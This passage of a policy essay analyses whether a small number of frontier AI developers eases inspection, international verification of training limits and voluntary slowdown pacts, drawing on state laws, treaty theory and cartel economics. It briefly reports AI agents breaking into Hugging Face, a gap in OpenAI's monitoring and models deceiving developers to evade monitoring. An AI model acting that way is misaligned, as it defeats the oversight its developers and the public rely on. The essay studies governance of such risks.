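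Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deceiving the developer to get around monitoring counts only if the model does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in, which caused no reported injuries, might not have qualified. To learn about such cases, an inspector would have to read the company's own logs.

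Following up on an inspection requires going back into the company. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation should answer after AI agents act against human intent, and the access that investigators might need. After an audit in Illinois, the company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the state's attorney general can then sue for penalties.

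### Costs per company and costs per model

Some of these tasks must be done for each company, such as negotiating access, learning how its security works and auditing it once a year. Others must be done for each model, such as testing it and reading the report that Illinois requires when a company releases it. The work of checking logs depends on how many kinds of AI agents a company runs.

Suppose an inspectorate needs four staff-years for each company and one for each model. These staffing figures are invented, but the model numbers come from a projection. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's note, reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in the Illinois act. Analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The table shows the yearly workload if five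 or twenty companies train those models.

| Year | Models | Staff-years, 5 companies | Staff-years, 20 companies | Saving from the smaller field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30 | 50 | 110 | 55% |
| 2030 | 200 | 220 | 280 | 21% |

Having fewer companies saves 60 staff-years of inspection in both 2027 and 2030, but this is a much smaller share of the work in 2030. The saving would be larger if the merged companies also dropped duplicate projects. If that left ten models instead of 30 in 2027, inspecting the five companies would take only 30 staff-years. But a company that takes over its rivals' chips might use them to train more models instead.

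Checking agents' logs can take less work than their volume suggests. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in one session in a thousand, an inspector needs to read about 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, whether the company ran a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Each kind of agent that behaves differently needs its own sample, so a merger saves work only if the merged company runs fewer kinds of agent than the separate companies did.

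Sampling doesn't work for an event that happens once, such as a break-in. To catch one, the company has to monitor every session automatically, and the inspector has to test the monitors. METR and Redwood Research were doing this kind of work when they found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

### The chance of an undetected breach

A smaller field might also have fewer places where something can go wrong. Suppose that each developer has a 5 percent chance per year of a serious safety breach that inspectors don't detect, and that breaches at different developers are independent. With N developers, the chance of at least one undetected breach is:

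1 − 0.95^N

This gives 23 percent with five developers and 64 percent with twenty.

The formula treats each developer as a single source of risk, however many projects it runs. Suppose twenty developers with one project each merge into five companies with four projects each. If each project carries the 5 percent risk, each merged company has a 19 percent chance of at least one breach. The chance across the whole field is still 64 percent, because the number of projects hasn't changed.

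Some of the risk probably comes from the company, for example from a careless security team that serves all its projects. Assume that company and project contribute equally to the original 5 percent chance of a breach, so that each avoids causing one with probability √0.95, or about 97.5 percent. Five companies with twenty projects between them then have a 47 percent chance of at least one breach. Under this assumption, the mergers reduce the risk from 64 percent to 47 percent, rather than to 23 percent.

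Mergers could also free staff to inspect each project more closely. The 5 percent risk per project might combine a 10 percent chance of a breach with a 50 percent chance that inspectors miss it. If closer inspection cut the chance of a miss to 25 percent, that risk would fall to 2.5 percent, and the chance of at least one undetected breach in twenty projects would be 40 percent. Hiring more inspectors could achieve the same without mergers.

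Breaches may not be independent either, because developers use some of the same software. The flaw that OpenAI's agents found in Brotli is an example of a shared flaw. If one such flaw were the only source of danger, the chance of any breach in a given year would be 5 percent whether there were five developers or twenty, and only the number of companies hit would differ.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

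A government can inspect a few companies without limiting how many there are. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as organisations. A company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power could determine whether the rules cover it. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

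Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with two other approaches. Rules for particular uses of AI seem to spare developers, but they raise costs for customers, who may then adopt less AI. Rules triggered by a model's properties go out of date. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and critics pointed out that cheaper computing would eventually put ordinary models above that threshold. Lawmakers added a minimum training cost of $100 million to reduce the problem. The scale of training is also a poor guide to what a system can do, because developers now combine several models with other software and can use more computing power when running them.

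Regulating the company would let inspectors examine risks that don't come from any one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention how a developer protects its secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. They cite financial services and insurance as precedents, because US regulators oversee companies in those industries, where risky products change quickly. They think the main task for now is to help policymakers and the public learn how serious the risks are, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

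The number of companies would matter more to inspectors' workload if they relied more on checking companies' procedures and tested only one model in five themselves. In the 2030 example, inspecting five companies would then take 60 staff-years and inspecting twenty would take 120, so the smaller field would halve the work instead of cutting it by a fifth.

But the inspectorate only needs there to be few large companies. A newcomer could start without permission and would come under the rules once its spending passed the threshold. Like a revenue threshold, a spending threshold could miss a small company with a dangerous model, but it would catch a company that had raised billions and sold nothing.

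### The rules that already cover a few companies

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all set a model threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserve some duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers under these laws must publish a safety framework, issue reports on their models and report critical incidents. Only Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

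The revenue test exempts small companies from only some duties. In Illinois, a developer with little revenue that trains a model above the threshold still has to report incidents and publish basic information about the model. A merger can also bring companies under the stricter duties. For example, two developers with $300 million each in revenue are below the revenue cutoff, but the merged company would be above it.

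Crowell & Moring note that the three state laws also apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever it is based, which in effect means every major frontier developer in the world. But an auditor can't do much if a foreign company refuses to open its records.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it covers more developers. Developers must evaluate such models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and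 Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of the same trend.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework for companies to give the government early access to frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes this framework as a continuation of the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

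On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
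- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Five of the six signatories are the American developers usually counted as at the frontier, and the sixth, Nvidia, supplies chips. The small field made agreement easier, since six companies could settle on a text at one meeting. But the text is a single page, and as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different checks.

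The details were still being settled in December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to hold a first board committee review by then.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would have more continuous access than a yearly auditor. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to hosting them and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. No law yet requires either company to keep its promise.

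The table compares these regimes as they stood in early December 2026, along with a bill in Congress.

| Regime | Who it covers | Outside inspection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No compulsory audit | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with a test of $100 million in computing costs | No compulsory audit | Takes effect in January 2027 |
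| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Yearly audit by a firm the company hires | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | In force, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Auditor the company hires | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December 2026 |
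| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Assessors inside the company | Voluntary pledges |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Independent audits | Pending in the House of Representatives |

The FRONTIER Act could replace much of this. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require audits and incident reports and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incidents.

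That may change when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite a report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Meanwhile, a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Illinois audits could therefore face a legal challenge before they begin.

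Audits under the Illinois act and the Accord mostly check whether a company follows its own rules and whether its controls work. Neither document sets a maximum level of risk. An inspector could examine all five leading companies thoroughly and find each in full compliance with a lenient policy it wrote itself. Having fewer companies doesn't help with this, because inspectors would still have no risk limit to check them against.

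### Who pays the inspectors?

Inspectors may become dependent on the companies they inspect, and a small field makes this more likely. An auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left, compared with 5 percent for an auditor with twenty. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose another one the following year.

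*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, alleges that this dependence already exists. It acknowledges METR's claim that it takes no money from AI companies, but asserts that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

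An opinion article by a critic of Amodei's proposals is weak evidence for either financial claim, and neither is established without the funders' or companies' own records. A grant from Open Philanthropy would give Anthropic no direct control over METR, though it would be a reason to publish funding sources. A contract worth $200 million a year would make the evaluator's income depend directly on the developer, but the Illinois rules would probably allow it as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

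METR also depends on companies for access. If it needs their consent to see internal models, a company that dislikes one report can refuse to take part in the next. A legal right of access would remove that threat, regardless of the number of developers.

A public body could choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already makes large developers share the cost of administering its act, but not the cost of the audits. If developers shared a $10 million inspection budget equally, five would pay $2 million each and twenty would pay $500,000 each. A larger group of developers can therefore pay for its own inspection, and the number of qualified inspectors is the harder limit.

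### When the company is stronger than its inspector

A very large developer can pay more than a regulator for the same experts, and it knows far more about its own models. The Illinois penalties are also small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalty for operating without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002 percent of that revenue, while the EU's 3 percent maximum would be $1.5 billion.

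Mergers weaken fixed penalties further. If ten companies with $5 billion in revenue each broke the same rule for the first time, they could face $10 million in fines in total, but a single company with their combined revenue would face $1 million for the same conduct. Fines set as a share of revenue avoid this problem. Mergers also leave inspectors with fewer companies to compare, which makes weak security harder to recognise.

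Large companies are easier to inspect in some ways, because they can afford the security teams, internal auditors and detailed records that an inspector needs, while a small developer may have kept no logs. This is a reason to prefer companies big enough to keep good records, but a rule requiring every frontier developer to keep them would serve the same purpose.

The most serious penalty is to stop a company's work, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could. Gertz and Kilcrease's warning about a dominant provider applies here. With five comparable suppliers, the government could suspend one and move its work to another. If only one were left, the government would have to shut down its own services to enforce the rule, and the company would know that.

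## Is a small number easier to bind by international agreement?

Illinois can fine a developer that breaks its law, but no court has such power over states that sign a treaty, so a treaty lasts only while its members find it worth keeping. Theories of cooperation between states suggest that small groups can sustain agreements more easily, but the members of those groups are governments, not companies.

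### Why more parties make cooperation harder

Two states in a prisoner's dilemma can keep each other honest if they expect to face the same choice many times. Each can play tit-for-tat, cooperating as long as the other does and retaliating when it cheats. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gave three reasons why this gets harder as the number of states grows:

- Bargaining costs more, because each state has to work out what all the others want and how they will behave. Oye contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to settle, with the European crisis of 1914, which involved many.
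- A larger group is more likely to include a state that can't tell whether others are cheating, can't control its own factions or cares little about the future. If each state has a 90 percent chance of being reliable, two states are both reliable 81 percent of the time, but twenty are all reliable only 12 percent of the time.
- Punishment is harder to aim. If one of two states cheats, the other can retaliate and hurt only the cheat. If one of twenty cheats and another drops the deal in response, the other eighteen suffer too and may also drop it.

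Institutions can help with all three problems. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which NATO members and Japan limited exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Members could see from its list of forbidden goods which sales broke the agreement, so they had no reason to retaliate over the others. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in the closing essay of the same 1985 collection, argue that institutions can reinforce tit-for-tat. Another contributor, Charles Lipson, describes how hundreds of creditors managed to cooperate in rescheduling countries' debts. But Oye points out that creating an institution itself takes a great deal of cooperation.

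States can also reduce the number of countries that have to agree by leaving most of them out. Oye warns that this usually reduces the benefits and can provoke the countries left out. It also doesn't work for every problem. Two countries can open their markets to each other and ignore everyone else, but an embargo fails if a single supplier outside the agreement keeps selling. A limit on dangerous AI is more like an embargo, because a developer in a country that hasn't signed could build what the members have agreed not to build.

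### How many states can keep a treaty going

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that treaties without outside enforcement achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), he showed that the largest group that can hold together without such enforcement depends on the costs and benefits.

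Suppose a country can cut its pollution at a cost of 4, and each country's cut is worth 3 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country gains by cutting alone, because it pays 4 and gets back 3. If two countries both cut, each pays 4 and receives 6, so each is better off by 2 than if neither had cut.

In the treaty Barrett considers, a country that cheats must make amends by cutting its pollution alone for a while. The others pollute during that time, and each gets a payoff of 3. If they instead forgave the cheat and everyone cut again, each would get 2 in a treaty between two countries and 5 in a treaty among three. A single victim does better by punishing, so the threat is believable when there are two countries. With three, the two victims would rather forgive, and a country tempted to cheat knows this, so in this example the threat doesn't deter it.

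In general, N countries can sustain full cooperation only if:

N ≤ (b + c)/d

Here c is the cost of cooperating, d is what each cooperating country's effort is worth to the other cooperators, and b is what it is worth to a country that doesn't cooperate. In the example this gives 7/3, so the limit is two countries. If 150 countries faced the same problem, each would gain 446 from full cooperation, but they couldn't sustain it. If cooperating instead costs 149 and each country's effort is worth 1 to everyone, the limit is 150 countries, but each gains only 1 from full cooperation. The most valuable agreements are therefore the hardest to keep in a large group.

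Barrett got a similar result when he assumed that countries always keep treaties they have signed but can choose not to sign. With the costs in the first example and five countries, only two sign. Those two gain 2 each, and the other three gain 6 each without doing anything. Some treaties discourage members from leaving by ending automatically if membership falls too low. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes one such treaty, a plant protection agreement between 22 countries in Southeast Asia and the Pacific.

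Later economists found that the limit on group size depends on how costs change as countries make deeper cuts, and that some cost curves allow groups of any size. Barrett also assumes that countries are identical, but American and Chinese organisations released nearly nine in ten of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample. Most other states couldn't break a limit on frontier training today.

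In Barrett's model, a group of two can always hold together, which favours a US–China agreement. But an agreement between two might not be enough. In the pollution example, an outsider benefits from the others' cuts without undoing them, whereas an outsider that built a dangerous AI system could wipe out the whole benefit of the others' restraint.

Much also depends on what each government thinks it would gain by cheating. If it believes an uncontrolled AI would harm its own country and its rivals equally, it will want to comply as long as the others do. Oye calls this a stag hunt, after a group of hunters who can catch a stag together but lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. States in a stag hunt mainly need assurance that the others aren't cheating, and inspections can provide it. If a government thinks winning the race is worth the risk, it will be tempted to cheat even when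 it knows everyone else is complying.

### States and companies

A treaty between the United States and China would have two parties whether each country had one frontier developer or fifty. But the number of developers affects whether a government can keep its promises. A state that agrees to a limit has to enforce it on its own companies, and Oye lists weak control at home among the reasons cooperation fails. Licensing would give a government more control, though the government would have to inspect each additional licence holder.

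A developer could also train models in data centres rented in a state that hasn't signed, so a two-party treaty would need rules about where members' companies operate as well as what they do at home.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed proposals. The institute is a research group that wants a halt to the development of AI much smarter than humans. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The agreement is meant to include nearly every country but require only a small number of states to approve changes.

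Verification would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments declare their AI chips and gather them in data centres that inspectors can monitor. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, anywhere else. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
2. Officials track new chips from the factory onward, and look for undeclared ones using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.
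3. Inspectors with continuing physical access check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
4. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place the host hasn't declared.
5. Members respond to violations with sanctions and export controls, and as a last resort they disrupt the project.

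The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the Illinois threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that limit. The proposal would therefore cover many developers that are far from the frontier today, and a regulator could not enforce it by watching only five large companies.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight verification proposals, including this one. They think inspectors could already prevent violations at monitored sites. Cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and devices on the chips would show what the chips were doing. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run to check the result. If inspectors still weren't sure, they could turn off the power.

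Inspections on this scale would need a lot of people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections as possible now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. It cites an assessment that the strictest form of auditing, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware, isn't yet feasible. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, which would particularly worry companies if the inspectors came from a rival country.

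### The problem of hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing power. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts (enough for roughly 10,000 H100s), mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

The limit proposed by Scher and colleagues is far below that size. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a training run might use half of that. At this rate, the 16 chips that anyone could keep without monitoring would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so that part of the limit looks well chosen. But they would pass 10²², the level at which a run needs approval, in about a week.

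A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. The chips would cost around $31 million at 2025 prices, and the site would draw about a tenth of the power it would need for satellites to detect it reliably. Finding it would depend on sales records, informants or a tip that led to a challenge inspection.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. If 1 percent of these remaining chips were in secret data centres, they could fill more than 30 sites with 1,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 percent of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

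*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that checks at monitored sites depend on the chip owner's cooperation, so they can't rule out training or research in small secret data centres. Better algorithms could make those secret sites more dangerous over time, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict some research. Interviews and whistleblowers would be the main ways of checking compliance with those restrictions.

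Most of this work depends on the number of chips and sites, not the number of developers. Having few developers might even draw attention away from the most likely violators, which are projects no one has heard of.

### Where the chip supply chain is narrow

A few companies control several steps of chip production. If thousands of factories made chips, the search for hidden ones would be hopeless. Akimitsu measured how concentrated these steps are, using the same index he used for AI developers. The table adds the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same score.

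| Step | Main suppliers | Index | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | Several large providers | 1,410 | 7.1 |

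TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think that officials could track every new AI chip from TSMC's factories to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, stop production altogether. With that tracking in place, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

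This concentration of chip production would help a treaty far more than having fewer AI developers would, but it also means that more governments have to take part. The United States and China can't inspect factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands without those governments' help, and Taiwan's status makes it an awkward partner in any agreement with Beijing. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) therefore proposes that the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories negotiate first. Other countries would then have a reason to join, because members would restrict non-members' access to the best hardware.

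Refusing to sell chips to countries outside the treaty could solve part of Barrett's problem, even though those countries would still benefit from the members' restraint. It costs members some revenue but doesn't require them to resume dangerous work, so it is a more believable threat than abandoning the treaty.

The threat would have less force against China. SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, already makes AI chips for Huawei without ASML's most advanced machines. China also has a chokepoint, since it produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such cases is losing the supply, not paying more for it, because the material is a tiny part of the final product's cost. Each side could therefore hurt the other by cutting off supplies, but neither could easily force the other to accept inspections.

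### What happened with earlier treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that having few producers makes an international agreement easier. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Roughly twenty companies made most of the world's supply in the mid-1980s, and DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could therefore track output at a small number of factories.

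But Barrett explains the treaty's success by its costs and benefits. A ban was worth so much more to rich countries than it cost them that each would have wanted one even if nobody else joined. It was harder to persuade poorer countries to join and to prevent production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which removed much of the benefit of staying out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* also credits hard limits on production that tightened over time.

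The Montreal Protocol still seems to have made a large difference. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* used countries' behaviour between 1976 and 1988 to estimate that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the treaty. That may overstate the effect, because scientists discovered the ozone hole only in 1985 and governments might have acted on it without a treaty. One of the protocol's main advantages was that CFCs could be replaced. An AI treaty would lack that advantage if governments see frontier AI as a source of power rather than a replaceable product. Trade bans may also be hard to apply to other problems. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, wrote that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy.

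The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers both thousands of industrial plants and the weapons stockpiles of a few countries. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, with more than nine-tenths held by the United States and Russia. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States eliminated the last declared stocks in 2023. In a normal year, inspectors visit about 240, or one in twenty, of the roughly 5,000 plants that could make or use relevant chemicals.

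The Chemical Weapons Convention's main failure had little to do with how many countries it had to bind. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its air force for sarin and chlorine attacks in 2017. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also include challenge inspections. A right to inspect will not help if governments are unwilling to use it, perhaps because they fear an embarrassing mistake or a request in return.

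Nuclear safeguards show that inspectors can handle many sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors around 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Its inspectors compare records with the material they find, watch sites remotely, take environmental samples and study satellite images. But only just over a dozen countries enrich uranium, which makes it easier to know where bomb material could come from.

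In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium elsewhere. They learned the extent of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then sought wider access to undeclared sites. AI inspectors could also miss secret work if they concentrated on the large data centres of a few well-known companies. They would have no equivalent to one of the IAEA's best tools, testing dust for traces of uranium, because a trained model can be copied and leaves no such traces.

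Even a treaty with only two members can fail. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other inspect the sites. They eliminated 2,692 missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile, and American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many as it liked.

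Scher and colleagues expect a similar problem with AI. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A deal between the two could therefore provide more time, but they would need to use some of it to bring in everyone else.

### The politics since July 2026

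The company employees who signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" wanted an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

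The signatories broadly supported having a way to slow AI development, but they didn't agree on what should follow, so their support doesn't amount to support for a treaty. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, though he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

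Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown, and Amodei also wrote in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. China's Foreign Ministry responded in September. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that Beijing called such appeals "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. China rejected Amodei's framing of the problem, but that doesn't show it would refuse a limit that applied equally to both countries. President Trump had refused to slow down because he thought China would catch up.

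The two governments nevertheless agreed to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

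Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think there is still room for cooperation because China doesn't yet appear to be set on racing to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race, since the United States could lose, trigger a war or lose control of the AI it built. They note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength. Counting chips would give the two governments something more definite to discuss, but it wouldn't show how capable the models trained on those chips were.

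An incident channel and regular talks impose no limits, but earlier rivals also started with communication. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not start inspecting each other's missile sites until 1988.

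## Can a few companies agree among themselves to slow down?

AI companies can talk to each other about slowing down without waiting for Washington and Beijing. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers said they wanted AI to advance more slowly. An agreement to do that would face the same problem as a cartel, even if its purpose were to protect the public. Members of a cartel agree to produce less so that prices rise, but each can then gain by secretly producing more, so the agreement lasts only if cheating costs a member more than it brings in. In a pact to slow AI, each company could likewise gain by secretly developing faster.

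### What holds a cartel together

Suppose n equal companies sell the same product and agree on a high price. Together they earn a profit of Π per period, so each gets Π/n. If one company secretly charges slightly less, it takes the whole market and earns Π for one period. The others then abandon the agreement, the price falls to cost, and no company makes a profit again.

Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of 1 earned in the next period. A company keeps to the agreement if its share for ever is worth at least as much as one period of the whole market:

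(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, so δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

For the agreement to hold, the discount factor must be at least 0.5 with two companies, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. The threshold rises because each company's share is smaller in a larger group, so a company that cheats and takes everything gets ten times its share in a group of ten, compared with twice its share in a group of two.

A period here is the time it takes the other companies to notice cheating. Suppose companies value next year's profit at 80 percent of this year's. A cartel of two can then survive if cheating goes unnoticed for up to about three years. The limit is one year with five members and less than six months with ten. On this account, an agreement is much easier to keep in a small field.

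### Where AI fits the cartel model badly

Companies can detect a rival's price cut because they lose customers, but progress inside a laboratory is much harder to see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities can undermine joint restraint. The New Indian Express' opinion article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests, which were too hard to detect from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. But from the outside, a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

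The cartel model also assumes that the others will be able to punish a cheat. A developer that secretly speeds up might get so far ahead that its rivals can never catch up, and then it has nothing to fear from them. To see how much this matters, suppose that the whole industry is worth 100 under a pact and that each company's share is 100/n. A cheat has a probability q of winning the entire 100 for good. If it fails, the pact collapses and the cheat is left with half its former share. It keeps to the pact only if:

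100/n ≥ 100q + (1 − q)(50/n), so q ≤ 1/(2n − 1)

The discount factor has dropped out, so in this version patience doesn't help. The table compares the two conditions.

| Companies | Lowest discount factor that sustains a cartel | Longest time cheating can go unnoticed | Highest chance of a permanent win that a pact can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 3.1 years | 33% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.8 years | 20% |
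| 5 | 0.80 | 1 year | 11% |
| 10 | 0.90 | Under 6 months | 5% |

Having fewer developers still helps, but two companies can't keep a pact if each believes that a secret sprint has an even chance of deciding the race. The New Indian Express article describes a two-player model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which a bigger advantage for the winner leaves less room for agreement. Agreement would be hardest under the belief President Trump expressed when he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins."

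A pact to slow down has one advantage over a price cartel, which is that a developer that cheats by speeding up could cause a disaster that also ruins the developer. In a field of five, a company with a 15 percent chance of winning permanently would value cheating at 23.5 and its share of the pact at 20. If it thought that speeding up also carried a 15 percent chance of a disaster that left it with nothing, the value of cheating would fall just below 20. Companies that take the danger seriously can therefore keep to a pact in conditions where an ordinary cartel would fail.

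The companies in these calculations are also equally strong, unlike real developers. A pact that holds everyone at the same speed preserves the leader's advantage, so the companies behind have less reason to sign it. If the pact instead lets them catch up, the leader has less reason to sign. Two companies of very different strength may find it harder to agree than four that are evenly matched.

### What happens in the laboratory

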